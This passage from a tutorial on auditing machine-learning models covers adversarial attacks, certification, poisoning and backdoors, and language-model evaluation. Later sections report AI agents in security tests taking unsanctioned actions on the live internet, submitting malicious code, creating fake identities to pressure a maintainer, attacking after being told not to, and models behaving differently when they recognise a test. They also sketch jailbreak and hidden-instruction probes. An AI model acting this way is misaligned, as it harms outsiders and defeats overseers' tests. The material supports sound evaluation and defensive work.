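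Auditors also have to state the denominator of the attack success rate. If they counted every wrong prediction as a successful attack, including the 90 errors the model made without an attack, they would report a success rate of 114/500, or 23%.

The minimum perturbation is the smallest change that makes the model err. For a linear model, with the change measured in the L∞ norm, it is |z| / Σ|wᵢ|. The applicant with z = 0.6 needs a change of 0.6/3.5 = 0.17 in each feature, or 0.6/1.5 = 0.40 if he can't alter his credit record. For a neural network, a successful attack shows that a change of a certain size is enough, but a smaller one may exist.

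Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly and whose minimum perturbation is larger than the budget. Its curve starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls as the budget grows. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports tests in which one CIFAR-10 network, JEM-0, had an accuracy of 92.8% without an attack, 42.6% at a budget of 4/255 and 6.4% at 8/255. Two networks' curves can cross, so a comparison at one budget may not hold at another.

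The curve is also a check on the attack. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same plain grey, and no classifier could beat chance. If the measured accuracy is still well above chance at that budget, the attack isn't working.

### Why a weak attack flatters a model

The same network can look much more robust under a weak attack than under a strong one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that one defended CIFAR-10 network was 86% accurate without an attack. Its accuracy was 60% under FGSM, 51% under PGD with 100 steps, and 48% under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. An auditor who required 55% accuracy under attack and tested only with FGSM would have passed the network.

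More steps do not always help, because some models have gradients that mislead the attack, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose the bank multiplied all of the loan model's weights, and its intercept, by 1,000. No decision would change, because z would keep its sign. But the applicant's z would rise from 0.6 to 600, and a computer would round his default probability to exactly 1. If he is going to default, the loss is 0, and so is its gradient for every feature. FGSM and PGD would then leave his application unchanged, and the auditor would count it as robust, even though a change of 0.2 in all three features would still get him a loan.

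Croce and Hein found that the gradients of one published network were almost all zero. The PGD attack with the usual loss had little effect on this network until they divided its scores by a constant, which changed none of its decisions.

### AutoAttack and the re-testing of published defences

AutoAttack was meant to prevent such mistakes by requiring no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts a case as robust only if all four fail:

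- **Auto-PGD with the usual loss:** a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and returns to the best point so far.
- **Auto-PGD with another loss:** the same search with a loss that stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant.
- **FAB:** a gradient-based search for the smallest change that causes an error.
- **Square Attack:** the query-only search described above, with up to 5,000 queries.

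The alternative loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other the highest score of any other class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the highest and third-highest scores,

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so its value doesn't change. But the fraction requires at least three classes, and the targeted version in AutoAttack requires four. An auditor therefore can't run AutoAttack unchanged on a model with two outcomes, such as the loan model. If that model is a logistic regression, the exact formula makes AutoAttack unnecessary.

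Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from 35 papers on defences. For the 49 models without a random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, where it was 0.03 points higher. The figure was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8. Some papers had used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but hardly those of 30 points.

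The table gives the accuracy (%) of three of the CIFAR-10 networks, named after the researchers who proposed the defences.

| Test | Mądry | Pang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1 | 93.5 | 79.3 |
| Auto-PGD, usual loss | 44.8 | 89.5 | 40.0 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 44.3 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| FAB | 44.8 | 0.0 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| All four combined | 44.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
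| Original paper | 47.0 | 31.4 | 52.4 |

The gradient attacks gave closely matching results on Mądry's network, and the query-only attack was weaker, as expected. Changing the loss function reduced the accuracy of Pang's network from 89.5% to zero. The query-only attack lowered the accuracy of Xiao's network more than any attack with full access did, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. Researchers still compare the attacks in AutoAttack this way. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square Attack found no errors that Auto-PGD had missed, and describes this as consistent with the absence of masking.

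Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of this literature, reports that a later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also discusses diffusion purification, a defence that uses an image generator to clean each input before classifying it. Its apparent robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and allowed for the randomness in the cleaning. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an attack built on a different principle produced about the same robust accuracy as AutoAttack.

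The main remedy for these gaps is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. In a 2019 checklist, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues called for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks, and checks that each attack has converged. Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time, and no fixed program can produce them. For instance, if the loan model had a filter for suspicious applications, the auditor would have to look for changes that fooled both the filter and the model at once.

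Auditors should also record the attack's settings. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and reported accuracies about 0.5% higher than the public scores for the same models. This difference is harmless when comparing models under the same settings, but it could change a verdict if the result is close to the acceptance criterion.

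### Where the leaderboards stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has ranked image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack since 2020. In an early version, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 94.8% without an attack and 0.0% under attack, while the best defended network scored 65.9% under attack. The leaderboard's paper, *RobustBench*, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, so that developers don't build defences that work only against AutoAttack.

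*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) examined the leaderboard's 186 robust models. The last column below is the average drop in ordinary accuracy, in percentage points, from normally trained networks to robust models of identical design. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

| Images | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Average cost |
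|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 |

The best CIFAR-10 score under the L∞ budget has risen by about nine points since 2020, but an attacker can still fool the best network on a quarter of the images. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, so these scores may not reflect the best defences of 2026.

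Bunzel also reports larger accuracy losses, such as 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, from comparisons that include networks of only similar design. These figures are less reliable. For the best CIFAR-100 model, his baseline of 95.34% is the figure he gives elsewhere for a network tested on the much easier CIFAR-10.

A loss of accuracy from a defence matters to an audit because the defence could help a model meet one claim but cause it to fail another. If adversarial training lowered the loan model's accuracy on ordinary applicants from 0.82 to 0.78, the bank might gain some protection against false incomes, but the model would no longer meet the bank's claim of 0.80.

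### Proving that no attack exists

A failed attack does not prove that a case is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certification proves, for some cases, that no change within the budget can alter the prediction, so the share of cases that are both correct and certified is a lower bound.

For the loan model, the two bounds are equal. The calculation that income and rent can lower z by at most 0.3 proves that no false statement within the budget will get the applicant a loan. For neural networks, the bounds usually differ. One MNIST network had an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack and a verified lower bound of 93.32%, which left only 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided.

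So small a gap is unusual, and exact proofs become very expensive for large networks. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put on a firm footing in 2019, needs only the model's predictions:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Classify all the copies and take the most common class as the prediction.
3. Calculate a cautious lower estimate, p, of the share of noisy copies that fall in that class.
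4. If p is above 0.5, certify that no change with an L2 size below R can alter the prediction, where R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

A small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many of the votes. With σ = 0.25, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32 when p = 0.90, and 0.58 when p = 0.99.

These guarantees apply only to the smoothed classifier, which votes over noisy copies, so a bank that used the original model could not rely on them. Because p is estimated from a sample, they can also be wrong, with a small probability that the auditor chooses. They can be weak against changes to every pixel. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.32 covers a change of only 0.32/√3,072 = 0.006 in every colour value, or about 1.5/255. Proofs also depend on the software that produces them, and Talluri notes that a benchmark for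 such programs uncovered bugs in three established ones.

### Poisoning and model extraction

All of these attacks alter the inputs of a finished model. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data. For example, a fraud ring could take out small loans, name the same employer on every application, and repay them all. The next version of the model might then treat that employer's staff as safe, and the ring could borrow large sums and default. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a certain trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may find nothing wrong by testing the model, so they also need to see where the training data came from. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the model. An attacker with a copy of the loan model could use its gradients to plan a false application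 in private, then submit it once. An auditor should therefore not assume that keeping the weights secret will prevent gradient attacks.

### Are small changes realistic?

Critics object that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Nick Frosst, then a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out that it is easier to make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by taking the sign down. Researchers at the security company McAfee used a two-inch strip of black tape, visible to anyone, to make a car's camera system misread a speed limit. Tiny alterations may also fail outside the laboratory, where a slight change in angle or lighting can undo them.

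Goodfellow and colleagues give a reason to test small changes to images. A digital photograph typically records each colour in 256 levels, and anything finer is lost. A classifier should not change its answer because of differences smaller than the camera can record. If it does, it is relying on something other than the content of the picture, which is a flaw in the model even if nobody ever attacks it.

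Mądry and colleagues describe robustness to a well-defined class of attacks as a "stepping stone" towards full robustness. A precise budget lets two auditors run the same test. A model that fails at 8/255 would also fail against an attacker allowed those changes and others, but passing doesn't show that the model would withstand other attacks. Talluri cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

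The objection is therefore strong when a developer cites a good L∞ score as evidence of security, but weaker when someone uses the same test to find faults. For the loan model, the auditor can avoid most of the problem by basing the budget on real behaviour. The bank could compare a sample of past applications with payslips to see how much people overstate their incomes.

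## What changes when the audited model is a language model?

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the invented bank now offers loan applicants a chat assistant that uses a language model hosted by another company. The bank claims that the assistant answers at least 90% of applicants' questions correctly. The auditor can keep the stages of the loan pipeline but has to change most of the tests inside them.

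### The model is only part of the system

The bank's assistant also has a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. A retrieval program finds relevant passages in the bank's documents, and a tool lets the model look up the status of an application. The audit covers all of these, as it does the loan model's feature code, because a change to any of them can change the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt for the chatbot Grok reached users of the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

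Faults can also arise in the connection between a language model and the software that uses it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested a program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions. The program gave the exact answer 1.2% of the time with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June version. In one case, the March version found the right answer but didn't write it in the format the program expected, so the program returned an error. An auditor who tested GPT-4 alone would have missed this error.

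### Who or what should mark the answers?

The simplest scorer is exact matching, which compares an answer with a stored one. It takes little compute and always gives the same result, but if the stored answer is "8.5%", it would reject "eight and a half per cent". It works best when the model has to choose from a list or return a number.

The details of the scoring rule can reverse a finding. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 programming problems. The share of answers that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%.

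Human raters can judge meaning, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. For *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, three experts judged whether a model had complied with a harmful request in each of 100 exchanges, with 95% agreement. Raters also need a precise rubric. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), raters counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. An auditor who wanted to estimate real damage would need a stricter rule and would probably count fewer harmful answers.

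The third option is a second language model that reads each answer and marks it against the rubric. It can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but different graders can give very different results. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several graders with human majority votes on 596 outputs. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 (the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of harmful outputs that it flagged), so it counted about 17% too many successful attacks (0.974 / 0.835 = 1.17). Three general chat models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06, so the least sensitive one would have reported less than a tenth of the true number.

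### Checking a grader against people

To validate a grader, the auditor asks people to label a sample of answers and compares their labels with the grader's. Suppose people label 100 of the bank assistant's answers correct and 100 incorrect. The grader accepts 90 of the correct ones, so its sensitivity, q₁, is 0.90. It rejects 70 of the incorrect ones, so its specificity, q₀, is 0.70.

The auditor then runs the grader on 1,000 new answers, and it accepts a share p of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting this score with a formula that dates from 1978:

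estimated accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the grader accepts 84% of the answers, the estimate is (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.90. If it accepts 66%, the estimate is 0.60. This grader's acceptance rate is therefore too low for a good assistant and too high for a bad one.

The corrected score is uncertain too. For the estimate of 0.90, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 1.00, so the bank's claim is "not established". Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so grading a million more answers by machine would barely reduce it. The auditor should instead collect more human labels for correct answers, because at this accuracy an error in q₁ changes the corrected score much more than an equal error in q₀.

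The formula still works when the share of correct answers changes, but only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to doubt that they do when somebody attacks the model. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under several attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four established graders did only slightly better than chance on average, although earlier work had reported close agreement with people.

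This probably overstates how bad the graders are, because the researchers saved labour by having people label only answers that another automatic grader had flagged as harmful. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to mark. Still, an auditor should validate the grader on answers the audited system gives under the same attacks.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives similar advice for comparing two models. One set of human labels may not work for both, because the grader may score one model's style more harshly. If the models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the wrong one appear better. Style can have a large effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which an apologetic opening shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%.

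### How many times to ask

A language model gives each possible next token a score, z, and picks one at random:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ / T) / Σ e^(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, controls how much the choice varies. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time when T is 1, and almost always when T is 0.1. Some variation remains even at a low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a host processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the scores.

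Before concluding that a model has changed, an auditor needs to know how much its answers vary when the same version is run again. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a survey of opinion questions at a temperature of 0.1. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than random variation would explain.

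Repetition matters even more for attacks. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. An auditor who tried it once would probably call the model safe, and even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 3%.

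But the tries may not be independent. Suppose an auditor has 100 wordings of an attack, and one always works while the others never do. The average success rate is again 1%, but the auditor is certain to succeed by trying each wording once and will never succeed by repeating one of the useless ones. The auditor should therefore use many wordings, repeat each one, and report both the share of tries that succeeded and the share of harmful requests for which at least one try succeeded. The auditor should base the number of tries on the threat model. If the bank blocks an applicant after 20 suspicious messages, an attack with an independent 1% chance of success per message has an 18% chance of working before the block.

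Repeated tries also produce more grading mistakes. The Best-of-N attack submits many versions of a request, each with random changes to its characters, and can use up to 10,000 tries per request. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a model that never complies will appear to have failed about ten times in 10,000 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N benefited disproportionately from such false alarms. It recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request and multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision.

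### When a hosted model changes

A hosted model can change without notice, and the auditor can't fingerprint it, just as they can't fingerprint the credit bureau's scoring program. A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem. In the study's first version, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

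The 500 numbers in the study were all prime. In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", and that neither did the divisions needed to check. They argued that the study had confused capability (what a model can do with a suitable prompt) with behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but they saw no evidence that its capability had declined.

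Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, and the June version classified almost every number as composite. The two tests gave different results partly because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues had not, and more than half of the composites in their range are even, so the March version could easily classify many of them correctly.

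For the bank, a change in behaviour can be as damaging as a loss of capability, because its software keeps using the prompts it was written with. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes can break products. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, since a new prompt may restore behaviour but can't restore a lost capability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also list prompt sensitivity as a general problem in testing language models, because a score may reflect the wording of the test as much as the model.

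Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. Detecting an unannounced change requires regular checks, and running a full benchmark every hour is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.
2. Record the log probabilities that the host returns for the likeliest tokens.
3. Repeat this in two periods and average each token's log probability within each period.
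4. Calculate the average absolute difference between the two periods.
5. Shuffle the replies between the periods to get a p-value, as in the drift tests.

In tests on altered copies of five models, this method detected changes better than a set of 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, although such models also made up most of the sample. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a change.

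The auditor can't tell from an alarm what changed. The host may have replaced the model or only its hardware, so the auditor should rerun the accuracy tests. A host could recognise the one-letter prompt and treat it differently. The method also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable models on one large marketplace returned.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that last requirement by searching for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied for most likely. On these prompts, a tiny change in the model can noticeably alter how often each token appears. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same set of ordinary prompts for every model, so the auditor doesn't have to search for new ones.

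### Four kinds of probe

A language model has no obvious equivalent of the limit on pixel changes, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Auditors instead group probes by what each probe changes.

| Probe | What the auditor does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording and typing errors | Asks the same question in other words, or with misspellings | A correct answer becomes wrong |
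| Long or irrelevant context | Adds unrelated documents and moves the useful passage around | The assistant overlooks the passage or uses the wrong one |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Puts a harmless command in a file that the assistant will read | The assistant obeys the file instead of the bank |
| Requests to ignore safeguards | Asks for forbidden help directly, through a story, or over several messages | The assistant complies |

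Each probe needs a comparison. When a probe rewords a question, a person should check that the meaning has not changed. When it adds irrelevant context, the auditor also asks the question without the extra text. A hidden command could call for a particular code word, so that the auditor can easily count how often the model follows it without causing harm. Tests of safeguards should include harmless requests on similar subjects, because an assistant that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

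Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects, and those effects can differ between versions of the model. In the test with prime and composite numbers, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. It made almost no difference to the June version, which answered without step-by-step reasoning.

Results on safeguards also become outdated. Chen and colleagues combined 100 sensitive questions with a popular story-based attack. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March 2023 and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate fell only from 100% to 96%. A fixed list of old attacks is therefore a weak test of a current model. Some newer methods use a second language model to rewrite each request after a refusal. An auditor with access to the weights can also use gradients to choose the words.

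### Keeping agents away from real targets

An agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. When the loan model fails a test, it leaves a wrong number in a file, but an agent can send messages, run code and change other people's systems during a test.

The *Incident Report* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published in August 2026 describes a failure that July, when the institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

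In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The test environment gave the agents open internet access, so they did not break out of it. AISI's staff noticed the behaviour only when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, three days after it began. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

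AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the task made it seem impossible to solve by the intended route, though agents also went out of bounds when the instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents not to target outsiders.

The figures are not an estimate of how often agents do this, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort and the runs were not independent trials. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Starting each run in a fresh environment would not have prevented this, because the accounts were outside that environment.

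Isolation can also fail by accident. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which a misconfiguration gave its Claude models internet access, although they had been told they had none. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how three of the models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued attacking, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to treating the exercise as a simulation, and a research prototype stopped.

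An auditor should therefore use a sandbox that holds even if the agent tries to get out, and test its isolation before each run by trying to reach an outside address from inside. For the bank's assistant, the auditor could supply invented customer records and an email tool that stores messages without sending them. AISI now plans to set detailed limits on network access, monitor runs as they happen, and check that each task is solvable.

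### When the model recognises a test

Simulating the environment makes a test safer, but the model may detect the simulation. In October 2026, AISI's researchers published a follow-up that used only simulated environments, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight models 100 invented cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also searched the models' written reasoning for statements that the results of their commands were fabricated.

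| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

If a model treats its targets as fake, it may launch attacks that it would not launch in real use, and the test will overstate the danger. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret, although its attacks still broke the rules of the task.

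The opposite error occurs when a model identifies a run as a test of its conduct and behaves better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it treats as real and in none of those it identifies as conduct tests. If it identifies 70% of the audit runs as tests, the auditor will measure a misbehaviour rate of only 3%.

Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of such a test in 2% of its runs. Anthropic's newer models mentioned it much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't determine whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests.

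Whether a model recognizes a test is difficult to measure. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time. Its written reasoning may have left out a suspicion it already had, or the question may have prompted one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from a different set of tests, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it was being tested.

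An auditor also cannot rely on asking a model what it would do. In a simulated continuation of the July incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

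Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model writes that the setting is simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model may have recognised the test. For the bank's assistant, the auditor could build test conversations from anonymised customer messages, which should be harder to recognise as tests. The auditor could then compare the results with logs of the assistant in ordinary use.

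## How certain can an audit's results be?

Even if a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, its score depends partly on chance. The usual calculations of uncertainty allow for this, but they assume a single test run once on a sample chosen beforehand, whereas real audits often involve dozens of tests repeated over months.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose the loan model had been right about 405 of the 500 applicants with known outcomes instead of 410. Its accuracy would be 0.81. The usual 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p measured on n cases is

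p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 0.81 on 500 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 500) = 0.034. The interval runs from 0.776 to 0.844, so the audit does not establish that accuracy is at least 0.80. Raising the lower end to 0.80 would require a margin of 0.01, and therefore 1.96² × 0.81 × 0.19 / 0.01², or about 5,900 cases. At a measured accuracy of 0.82, about 1,420 cases would be enough, because the margin could be 0.02, and doubling the margin cuts the number of cases needed to about a quarter.

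Even with 5,900 cases, a model whose true accuracy is 0.81 would have only an even chance of passing, because its measured accuracy is as likely to be below 0.81 as above it. For an 80% chance, the auditor would need about 12,000 outcomes, which is more than the 10,000 current applicants. It's better to work out the required sample size before paying for the audit.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which applicants were sampled. If short loans are over-represented among the known outcomes, collecting 5,900 outcomes would give a narrow interval around the wrong number.

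Each metric also has its own sample size. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, points out that the sample size for recall is the number of positive cases, not all labelled cases. If 50 of the 500 applicants defaulted and the model correctly flagged 30 of them, its recall is 0.60, with an interval of about 0.46 to 0.72.

### Small samples and related cases

The usual formula, known as the Wald interval, works badly for small groups and for scores near 0 or 1. Suppose the model is right about all 20 applicants from one branch. The formula gives a margin of zero, as if the auditor knew that the model never makes mistakes there. The Wilson interval avoids this:

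(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval's midpoint is roughly the model's score after adding two correct answers and two wrong ones. For the 20 applicants, the interval runs from 0.84 to 1.

Anglin simulated samples from classifiers of known accuracy. When samples had fewer than 50 cases and accuracy was high, the 95% Wald interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less. The 95% Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the Wald interval has the same weakness in small tests of language models.

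There is no simple formula for a confidence interval around F1, so auditors often use a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their cases, with replacement, and recalculate F1. They repeat this a thousand times or more and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Anglin found that these intervals also miss the true value too often in small samples. To remedy this, she adds one imaginary case of each kind (true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative) before resampling.

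All these methods treat the cases as independent. Suppose the auditor tests the bank's chat assistant on 500 questions, ten from each of 50 customers. If the assistant copes better with some customers' writing than with others', ten questions from one person provide less information than ten from different people. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

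where B is the number of questions per customer and ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between customers. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 500 questions are then worth about 263 independent ones, and the interval should be 38% wider.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose an auditor runs 300 independent random trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but a rate of 0.5% would also fit the result. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so showing that failures are rarer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials.

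A failure rate estimated from random tests doesn't predict how often an attacker who searches for failures will succeed. Suppose one in 10,000 possible versions of a false loan application would get past the model. An auditor who tries 300 versions at random will probably find no failures and correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. But an applicant who has worked out the model's weights can calculate which version succeeds and submit only that one.

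The rule does apply if the auditor runs one fixed attack on 300 randomly chosen applications and the attack fails every time. That attack would then succeed on fewer than about 1% of applications, though a better attack might succeed on all of them.

### Many tests at once

An auditor who tests 20 features for drift at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Confidence intervals have the same problem. As *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes, three separate 95% intervals do not have a 95% chance of all being right.

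The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 features is flagged as changed only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests are related, but it can miss real changes.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published by two statisticians in 1995, controls the false discovery rate instead. This is the average share of false alarms among the features flagged. For m tests, it works as follows:

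1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th p-value a limit of 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit.
4. Flag that feature and every feature above it.

Suppose these are the five smallest p-values from the 20 tests, and the other 15 are all above 0.05:

| Feature | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
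| Debt | 0.0019 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| Credit history | 0.0082 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| Rent | 0.0085 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| Loan length | 0.0210 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag all five features. Bonferroni flags only income and debt. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first four, including credit history, which misses its own limit but is flagged because rent, ranked below it, meets its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

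The choice between the Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. An auditor who uses the drift tests only to decide where to look next can tolerate a few false alarms and use Benjamini-Hochberg. Bonferroni is safer if a single alarm would take the model out of use.

Some claims need no correction for multiple testing. Suppose a bank claims that its model's accuracy is at least 0.80 in each of five regions, and the auditor will support the claim only if all five 95% confidence intervals are above 0.80. A region whose true accuracy is below 0.80 has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, and testing the other four regions doesn't increase that chance.

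### Why repeated looks mislead

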